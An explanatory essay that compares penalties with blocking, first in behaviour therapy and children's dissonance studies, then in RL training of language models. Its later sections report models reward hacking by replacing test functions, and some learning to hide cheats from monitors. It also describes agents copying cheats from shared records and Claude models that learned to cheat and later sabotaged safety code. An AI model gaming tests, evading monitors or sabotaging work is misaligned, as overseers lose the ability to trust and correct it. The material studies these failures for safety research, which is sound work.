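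The pattern in Lerman and Iwata's patient suggested that blocking worked as punishment. Smith, Russo and Le (1999), in *Distinguishing Between Extinction and Punishment Effects of Response Blocking*, repeated the procedure with a woman who poked her eyes, and her results suggested extinction. FORRT's atlas, which tracks attempts to repeat published studies, lists this as a failed replication in its entry on *A Methodology for Distinguishing between Extinction and Punishment Effects*. That label is a little harsh, because each study treated only one person, the two had different habits, and the method exists because blocking may affect people differently. Neither result supports a general claim that blocking works as punishment or as extinction.

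Blocking can also reinforce a response or have no effect on it, according to an abstract on Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behaviour therapists. The abstract describes a short assessment that uses arbitrary, harmless responses to find out how a person reacts to blocking before a therapist relies on it. Blocking might reinforce a response if, for example, the person enjoys the contact. Rescue could similarly reinforce a robot's risky behaviour if the robot earns more reward by getting into danger and waiting for help.

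Blocking one act can also change others. Behaviorist Book Club also reproduces the abstract of a 2003 study of a woman with autism who tapped her head and teeth. When therapists blocked the tapping, she wrung her hands more and played less with the leisure items in front of her. Counting only her attempts to tap would have missed both changes. The researchers concluded that blocking had accidentally punished the play. A penalty that arrives late can likewise suppress the wrong action in an RL agent.

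### A toy that nobody was guarding

None of these experiments compared a threat with a physical block and then measured what the learner wanted afterwards. Two studies of children come closer. In *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior* (1963), Elliot Aronson and Merrill Carlsmith had 22 preschool children rank five toys. The experimenter forbade each child to play with the second favourite and left the room. Each child went through this twice, some weeks apart, once with a mild threat (the experimenter would be annoyed) and once with a severe one (the experimenter would be very angry and would take all the toys away for good). No child touched the forbidden toy under either threat, so the two appeared equally effective.

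The children then ranked the toys again. After the mild threat, 8 of the 22 liked the forbidden toy less than before and 4 liked it more. After the severe threat, none liked it less and 14 liked it more. In another condition, the closest to an action mask, the experimenter made no threat but took the toy out of the room. Again, no child liked the toy less afterwards, and most liked it more.

Random changes of mind can explain part of the first result, because a toy in second place can rise by only one place but fall by three. Random changes can't explain why the toy never fell after a severe threat or after removal. Aronson and Carlsmith drew on the theory of *cognitive dissonance*, which holds that people adjust their attitudes to make sense of what they have done. A child has an obvious reason for not playing with the toy when the threat is severe or the toy is gone, but a mild threat is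 a weaker reason, and the child can add to it by deciding that the toy isn't so good.

Jonathan Freedman tested whether the effect extends from rankings to behaviour, and whether it lasts, in *Long-Term Behavioral Effects of Cognitive Dissonance* (1965). Primary-school boys heard a mild or a severe threat against playing with an attractive robot, and almost all of them left it alone. Some weeks later, a different experimenter let them play with whatever they liked in the same room. Roughly seven in ten of the boys who had heard the severe threat played with the robot, compared with roughly three in ten of those who had heard the mild one.

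In Freedman's study, the experimenter stayed in the room with some of the boys during the original session. The mild threat had no advantage for these boys. It seems to have produced lasting restraint only in boys who could have disobeyed unobserved and chose not to.

This makes it hard to apply the result to an ordinary RL agent, which doesn't have to explain its restraint to itself. For such an agent, a milder penalty is only a smaller number, and in some conditions it is too small to outweigh the reward. The agents in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that took the shortcut whenever the supervisor was away had nothing like the reason for holding back that the boys given a mild threat had.

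The children's studies were also small. Freedman had about 20 boys in each group, and chance alone would produce a gap of that size about three times in a hundred. Mark Lepper extended the finding in 1973, when children who had resisted a toy under a mild threat later cheated less in an unrelated game than those who had resisted under a severe one. The theory behind these results did less well in a large modern test with adults. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 4,900 students in 39 laboratories who were asked to write essays against their own opinions. Students who felt free to refuse did not change their minds more than students who felt obliged to write, although the theory predicts they would, for the same reason that a mild threat should work better than a severe one. This weakens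 the usual explanation for what Freedman saw the boys do, but not the observation itself.

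## Penalties and blocks in the training of language models

Several teams that train language models with RL have tried both penalties and blocks on the same misbehaviour and counted how often the model still attempted it. The misbehaviour is usually *reward hacking*, or cheating, in which the model exploits a flaw in the grading to earn a high score instead of doing the task. Faking a programming test is not catastrophic, but a developer would have much the same tools against a more dangerous action.

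### How an attempt earns its score

A language-model agent acts by writing text. Some of that text is tool calls, which are commands to other software, such as to run a program or edit a file. Many developers train such agents with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same task, and a program scores each one. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes all the text of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

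To penalise an action, the developer subtracts something from the score of any attempt that contains it. Blocking can mean three different things:

- The software refuses a tool call, with or without an error message that the model can read.
- The developer closes the loophole, for instance by moving the tests to a place the model can't edit.
- The training program drops any attempt that a detector flags. The action has already taken effect by then, so this blocks only what the model would have learned from it.

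Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task. Two succeed honestly, two cheat and four fail, and passing the tests earns a reward of 1. The table gives the advantages before dividing by the standard deviation.

| Treatment of the cheats | Honest success | Cheat | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Penalty of 1 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Penalty of 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
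| Loophole closed | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Cheats dropped | +0.67 | No update | −0.33 |

Without intervention, training reinforces cheating as strongly as honest work. Closing the loophole has the same effect as a penalty equal to the reward, because either way a cheat scores the same as a failure. Dropping cheats from training neither reinforces nor discourages them, so they become rarer only if training makes other answers more likely.

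A model may learn nothing about what to do instead from a refusal it can't detect. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, built a task in which an agent had to read an access-control file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the software reported success but wrote nothing. The agent never tried the missing step, so there was nothing for a reward to reinforce, and every method that relied on reward alone ended with a success rate of zero. A single demonstration of the correct sequence raised the success rate on new examples to 100 per cent.

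### A penalty on a single command

Li and Shi mainly study rules that an agent can break and still complete its task. An agent that phones a bank for a customer might settle a dispute faster by skipping the authentication steps, and a reward for settled disputes would encourage this. In their method, a program checks each action against fixed rules and applies the penalty to the words of the command that breaks a rule. Under ordinary GRPO, the penalty would also make the harmless commands around that command less likely.

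They tested the method on TerminalBench, a set of tasks in which an agent runs real shell commands inside an isolated computer environment. The rules penalised destructive commands, such as deleting a database. The table gives averages over five training runs of a model with 4 billion parameters.

| | Task reward and penalty | Task reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
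| Productive actions per episode | About 13 | About 4 |
| Tasks solved | 9.7% | 12.2% |

The penalised agent took one harmful action for every 20 productive ones, whereas the other agent took nearly as many harmful actions as productive ones. The penalised agent had therefore not become safer by doing less. But it still did something destructive about twice in every three episodes. Neither agent solved many tasks, so the experiment can't show whether a more capable agent would give up effective shortcuts as readily.

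On simpler administrative and customer-service tasks, the full method raised the share of episodes without a violation from near zero to almost 100 per cent, with little loss of success. Li and Shi derive four design rules from these experiments:

- Penalise a specific action that a program can recognise, never a lack of progress. The cheapest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps.
- Keep the reward for completing the task as the main reason to act.
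- Pair each penalty with a small reward for the permitted alternative.
- Make sure the model sometimes takes that alternative, with a few demonstrations if necessary, and use fixed rules that it can't satisfy in some unintended way.

The second rule guards against what Li and Shi call the *inaction trap*. In one experiment, a model with 30 billion parameters tried to prove theorems and received a penalty for each faulty step, but no reward for a proof. In all three runs it ended up proving almost nothing. When they added a reward for progress, two of three runs still collapsed, while the third went on to prove every theorem. Faulty steps are a normal part of looking for a proof, so this penalty fell on almost any serious attempt, as the penalty for invalid commands did in µRTS.

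A badly chosen rule can cause the same problem even when the task reward stays in place. In a simulation of airline customer service, general rules such as "confirm before calling" had little to do with which customers' requests the model should grant, and the model learned within a few updates to avoid the risky calls altogether. Rules that matched the airline's procedures didn't have this effect, but training with them worked no better than training with the task reward alone.

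The fourth rule explains why Li and Shi prefer a program to a model's judgement. In a test with three runs per method, a penalty from fixed rules reduced violations to 0.38 per episode. When the model acted as judge, violations stayed at 0.94, although the judge caught every one. Li and Shi blame its false alarms, which made up about 6 per cent of its verdicts. Even at this rate, an agent that follows the rules is still penalised for some good actions, which hides the difference between good and bad actions that it needs to learn.

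A penalty can also give GRPO a training signal when the task reward provides none. If all eight attempts at a task fail, their scores are equal and every advantage is zero. If one of the eight also ran a destructive command and lost 1 point for it, its advantage is −0.875 and the others' is +0.125, so the model learns to avoid the command before it can do the task. But when all eight attempts avoid the command, the penalty no longer makes their scores differ, so nothing in the update maintains the avoidance. The model can then forget it, just as an Atari agent can once it has stopped causing disasters.

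Li and Shi fade out the penalty and its paired reward once violations have become rare, and agents trained this way still committed almost no violations at the end of training. This is encouraging, but fading out the penalty late in one training run is a much easier test than training for a long time on new tasks without the penalty.

### When the model stops answering

Developers who want a language model to stop inventing facts sometimes give it +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. If the model has probability q of being right, answering scores q − λ(1 − q) on average, so the model should answer whenever q is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.8 when the penalty λ is 4.

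Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, show that a model in training can stop answering questions altogether. Suppose it would be right 90 per cent of the time on half the questions and 20 per cent on the other half. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 4, answering is worth 0.5 on average on the easy questions and −3 on the hard ones. The best policy is to answer only the easy half. But if the model has a single tendency to answer across both halves, the average value of answering is −1.25, so training lowers that tendency.

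The usual penalty for drifting from the original behaviour doesn't stop the slide, and Che and colleagues show why. If v is the logit for answering, v₀ its original value, p the probability of answering, m the average value of an answer and β the weight of the drift penalty, then

change in v ∝ p(1 − p) [ m − β(v − v₀) ].

The factor p(1 − p) multiplies both terms, so as answers become rare, the pull back towards the original behaviour weakens along with the push away from it. With m at −1.25 and β at 0.01, the two balance only when v is 125 below its starting point, where the model would practically never answer. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −1.25 towards 0, so a developer who watches only the reward curve sees steady improvement.

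The collapse was fast in a real model with 1.5 billion parameters. Che and colleagues tracked the model's median probability of answering 500 questions that it could answer well. The median fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates in all three runs. The model was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time when it was forced to answer. The median stayed at 1.000 in a comparison that removed the influence of the hard questions' rewards, so the penalties on hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones.

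GRPO's normalisation adds to the problem by cancelling out the size of the penalty when answers are rare. If one attempt in a group of 16 gives a wrong answer and the rest decline, the wrong answer's advantage is −√15, or about −3.9, whether the penalty is 1 or 100. A single right answer among 15 attempts that decline gets +3.9. When answers are this rare, the model therefore learns to answer whenever it is right more than half the time, as it would with a penalty of 1, whatever threshold the developer intended.

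Che and colleagues address this problem by having the model answer every question in training and report its confidence. Training rewards correct answers and accurate confidence, and the developer withholds low-confidence answers only after training. On the same mixture of questions, the share the small model would answer rose from 47 per cent to about 80 per cent, and its accuracy rose from 43 per cent to 69 per cent. This method moves the restraint from the model's policy to a filter outside it, which suits wrong answers better than catastrophic actions because a wrong answer in training hurts nobody.

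A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, also stopped answering within ten updates and stayed that way for about 6,000. It began to answer again between updates 6,300 and 7,900. This recovery was welcome, but it shows that a suppressed action can return as training continues, even after a long period near zero. Answering easy questions earned reward, which favored the return of answering. A catastrophic action might also earn reward once its penalty ended.

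### The same cheat under different treatments

*Steering RL Training* (2025), by Aria Wong and colleagues, provides the most direct comparison between penalising and dropping. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on programming problems and left a loophole that let it replace the function that ran the tests. Before training, the model did this in 0.09 per cent of its answers. In every run without protection, it learned to use the loophole within about 100 updates, and the finished models cheated 79 per cent of the time.

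The researchers then either gave flagged attempts a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution or dropped them from training. With perfect detection, models trained with the penalty cheated about 0 per cent of the time, and models trained with dropping cheated 0.9 per cent of the time. Both solved more problems honestly than a model trained with the loophole closed. The cheating rate rose slowly under dropping, even though training ignored every successful cheat. The detector didn't flag correct solutions that also replaced the test function. These earned full reward, which probably sustained the habit of replacing it.

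With imperfect detectors, cheating passed 20 per cent in four of about 15 runs that dropped flagged attempts from training, and in one of about 15 that penalised them. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in three. At the same detector accuracy, models trained with dropping solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with a penalty, because a false alarm removed an honest answer from training instead of punishing it. But when a detector flagged more than half of all attempts, dropping them left the model learning mostly from the few cheats the detector had missed, and cheating spread within a few updates.

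The model trained with the loophole closed was also safe when the researchers opened the loophole for the test. This isn't good evidence that it had learned to avoid cheating, because it had hardly ever cheated to begin with and had never been rewarded for cheating. If training had continued with the loophole open, it would probably have discovered the cheat as quickly as the unprotected models did. A penalised model has at least received lower scores for cheating, but the benchmark tested only finished models, so it doesn't show how long such a model would keep avoiding the cheat if training continued without the penalty.

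A larger study by the same team, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), was less favourable to penalties. It used ten runs per method and doubled the length of training. Most penalised runs ended in cheating, whether the detector read the model's internal activity or was a separate language model that judged its answers. Dropping didn't prevent cheating either. Penalising misbehaviour that a detector catches can also teach a model to conceal it, which is one reason Wong and colleagues recommend dropping over penalties for detectors that read internal activity.

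The detector seems to matter more than the choice between the two methods. In the earlier benchmark, the detector that read internal activity was trained on examples of this cheat. In the later study it was trained on other material, and when the team gave it examples of the cheat, the penalties worked again. *hacktrace* (2026) found a similarly large difference between two detectors used as penalties. Between updates 260 and 360, the cheating rate was 0.0 per cent with one and 50.9 per cent with the other.

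A simple calculation shows that detection errors can make cheating worth more than honest work. In this task, a correct solution earned 3 and code in working order another 0.5. If the detector is right 90 per cent of the time and the penalty is 3, a cheat is worth 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt succeeds about 35 per cent of the time and is wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the time, so it is worth about 1.25. If the detector is right only 70 per cent of the time, the cheat is worth 1.4 and the honest attempt 0.65. Doubling the penalty at that accuracy puts honest work ahead again, at −0.25 against −0.7, but both are then worse than doing nothing that the detector might flag.

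Wong and colleagues found that light penalties, or detectors that missed too many cheats, did not reduce cheating. When they doubled the penalty and scaled it to the detector's suspicion score, 40 per cent of runs degenerated until the model gave almost no correct answers.

Cheating was also less common when honest work was rewarded more often. When the team replaced some hard problems with easier ones, 60 per cent of unprotected runs ended in cheating, compared with all of them on the hard set.

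In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared a penalty with a different kind of dropping, done *before* RL. Their models had to solve arithmetic puzzles but could also tamper with the puzzle or its test. The models first learned from about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, and about 1.2 per cent of these contained cheats. After RL, the most susceptible model cheated in 96 per cent of its answers.

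Removing the cheats from those solutions before training kept cheating near zero throughout RL, although the loophole stayed open. Honest success reached about 78 per cent, the best result of any method. Penalties during RL also worked, and larger ones worked better. A cheat received a reward of 1 − p, where the penalty p was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and a failure received 0. Honest attempts therefore had to succeed more than 75 per cent of the time to average a higher reward than cheating under the smallest penalty, but only more than 25 per cent of the time under the largest. All the penalties brought cheating below 20 per cent while honest success kept improving.

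Dropping did so well here because it removed the examples that had introduced the model to cheating. In *Steering RL Training*, the model discovered the cheat during RL, and new instances had to be dropped from then on. Starting without examples of cheating prevents a habit from forming only if the model is unlikely to find the action by itself. Two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained with RL alone, without example solutions, still learned to cheat.

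The effect of the penalties also carried over to other programming tests. On HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, increasing the penalty reduced the share of passing answers that were cheats from 38 per cent to 15. On a harder set, the share fell from 14 per cent to 3. The cheats on these tests took a different form, so the model had learned to avoid more than one trick.

Carry-over matters because learning to cheat can lead to worse behaviour. Khalifa and colleagues describe a study Anthropic published in November 2025 in which Claude models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks later cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged code for safety research. *Steering RL Training* reports that Anthropic also found that a penalty based on accurate labels reduced this effect in a large model.

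### A rejected cheat can still spread

An agent in a team can also learn of a way to cheat from another agent's work, even outside training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments in which more than 20,000 agents, based on released models, worked on programming tasks. Each task had one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report the issue if they couldn't complete the task as written.

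Agents could read a shared record of their teammates' programs. In one experiment, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. When the record marked it as accepted, 96 per cent of them cheated. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, 68 per cent still cheated. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 (34 per cent) of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat.

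It is hard to say how much of that 34 per cent the rejected cheat caused. Agents who had seen no cheat cheated in 4 of 68 cases under one version of the instructions, but in 30 of 68 when they were told that programs passing the visible tests would count as accepted. The network experiments give a cleaner comparison. In groups of 256 agents, where no program carried a label, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

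A rejection in the record was only information, not a penalty in the reinforcement learning sense, because the models' weights never changed. The record also contained a working program that passed a test honest programs had failed. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, and that they also use the cheat as a method they might not have thought of. The second explanation accounts better for copying after a rejection. If it is right, removing a rejected cheat from the record might protect a team better than marking it as rejected. Vaid proposes this comparison as a future test.

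Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating more than rejection did. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings were less effective when the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record, with 82 per cent of agents still cheating after a warning, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label.

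The habit lasted only within a single conversation. There, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat then cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that hadn't. When new agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39 per cent cheated. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

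Cheating can spread quickly among agents that share their work. According to the technology site tbreak, Google DeepMind published a case study in September 2026 in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked proofs, and within 27 minutes fake solutions had spread through a shared library to all the remaining problems. Blocking or penalising each agent separately would have left the library as a source of further cheating.

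### Refusals after further training

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and customers often train the same models further. Refusals are a good test of whether learned avoidance lasts, because this later training is usually harmless and contains no dangerous requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that such training typically causes a sharp rise in unsafe answers. It cites work from 2024 in which the rise sometimes reached its maximum after as few as 100 training examples.

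Even fine-tuning on school mathematics problems can substantially weaken a model's refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found this in both models it tested, though refusals weakened less than after training on harmful material. A method that protected the parts of the model involved in refusing preserved refusals much better, and its performance on the maths was competitive.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found a less uniform pattern. They fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets with four settings, and tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests after each of five passes through the data. On the tasks with checkable answers, safety generally fell in the first two passes and then recovered. At the end, the two models with 8 billion parameters gave about as many harmful answers as before fine-tuning,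 one with 4 billion gave fewer, and only the smallest had become less safe on average.

Some of the apparent losses in safety were measurement errors. After training on multiple-choice questions, certain models answered unsafe requests with a single letter, and the safety judge marked many of these meaningless replies as harmful. Two judges, one looking for harmful content and the other for refusals, also disagreed about how much had changed. Earlier estimates of how much refusals declined may therefore be too high in some cases, particularly after training on very short answers.

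Recovery by the final pass would not be enough when the action is catastrophic, because a developer who stops training early could release the model at its least safe point. All these measurements also come from supervised fine-tuning. Refusals might last longer under later RL, since Hu and colleagues' robot-control models forgot far less under RL than under supervised fine-tuning.
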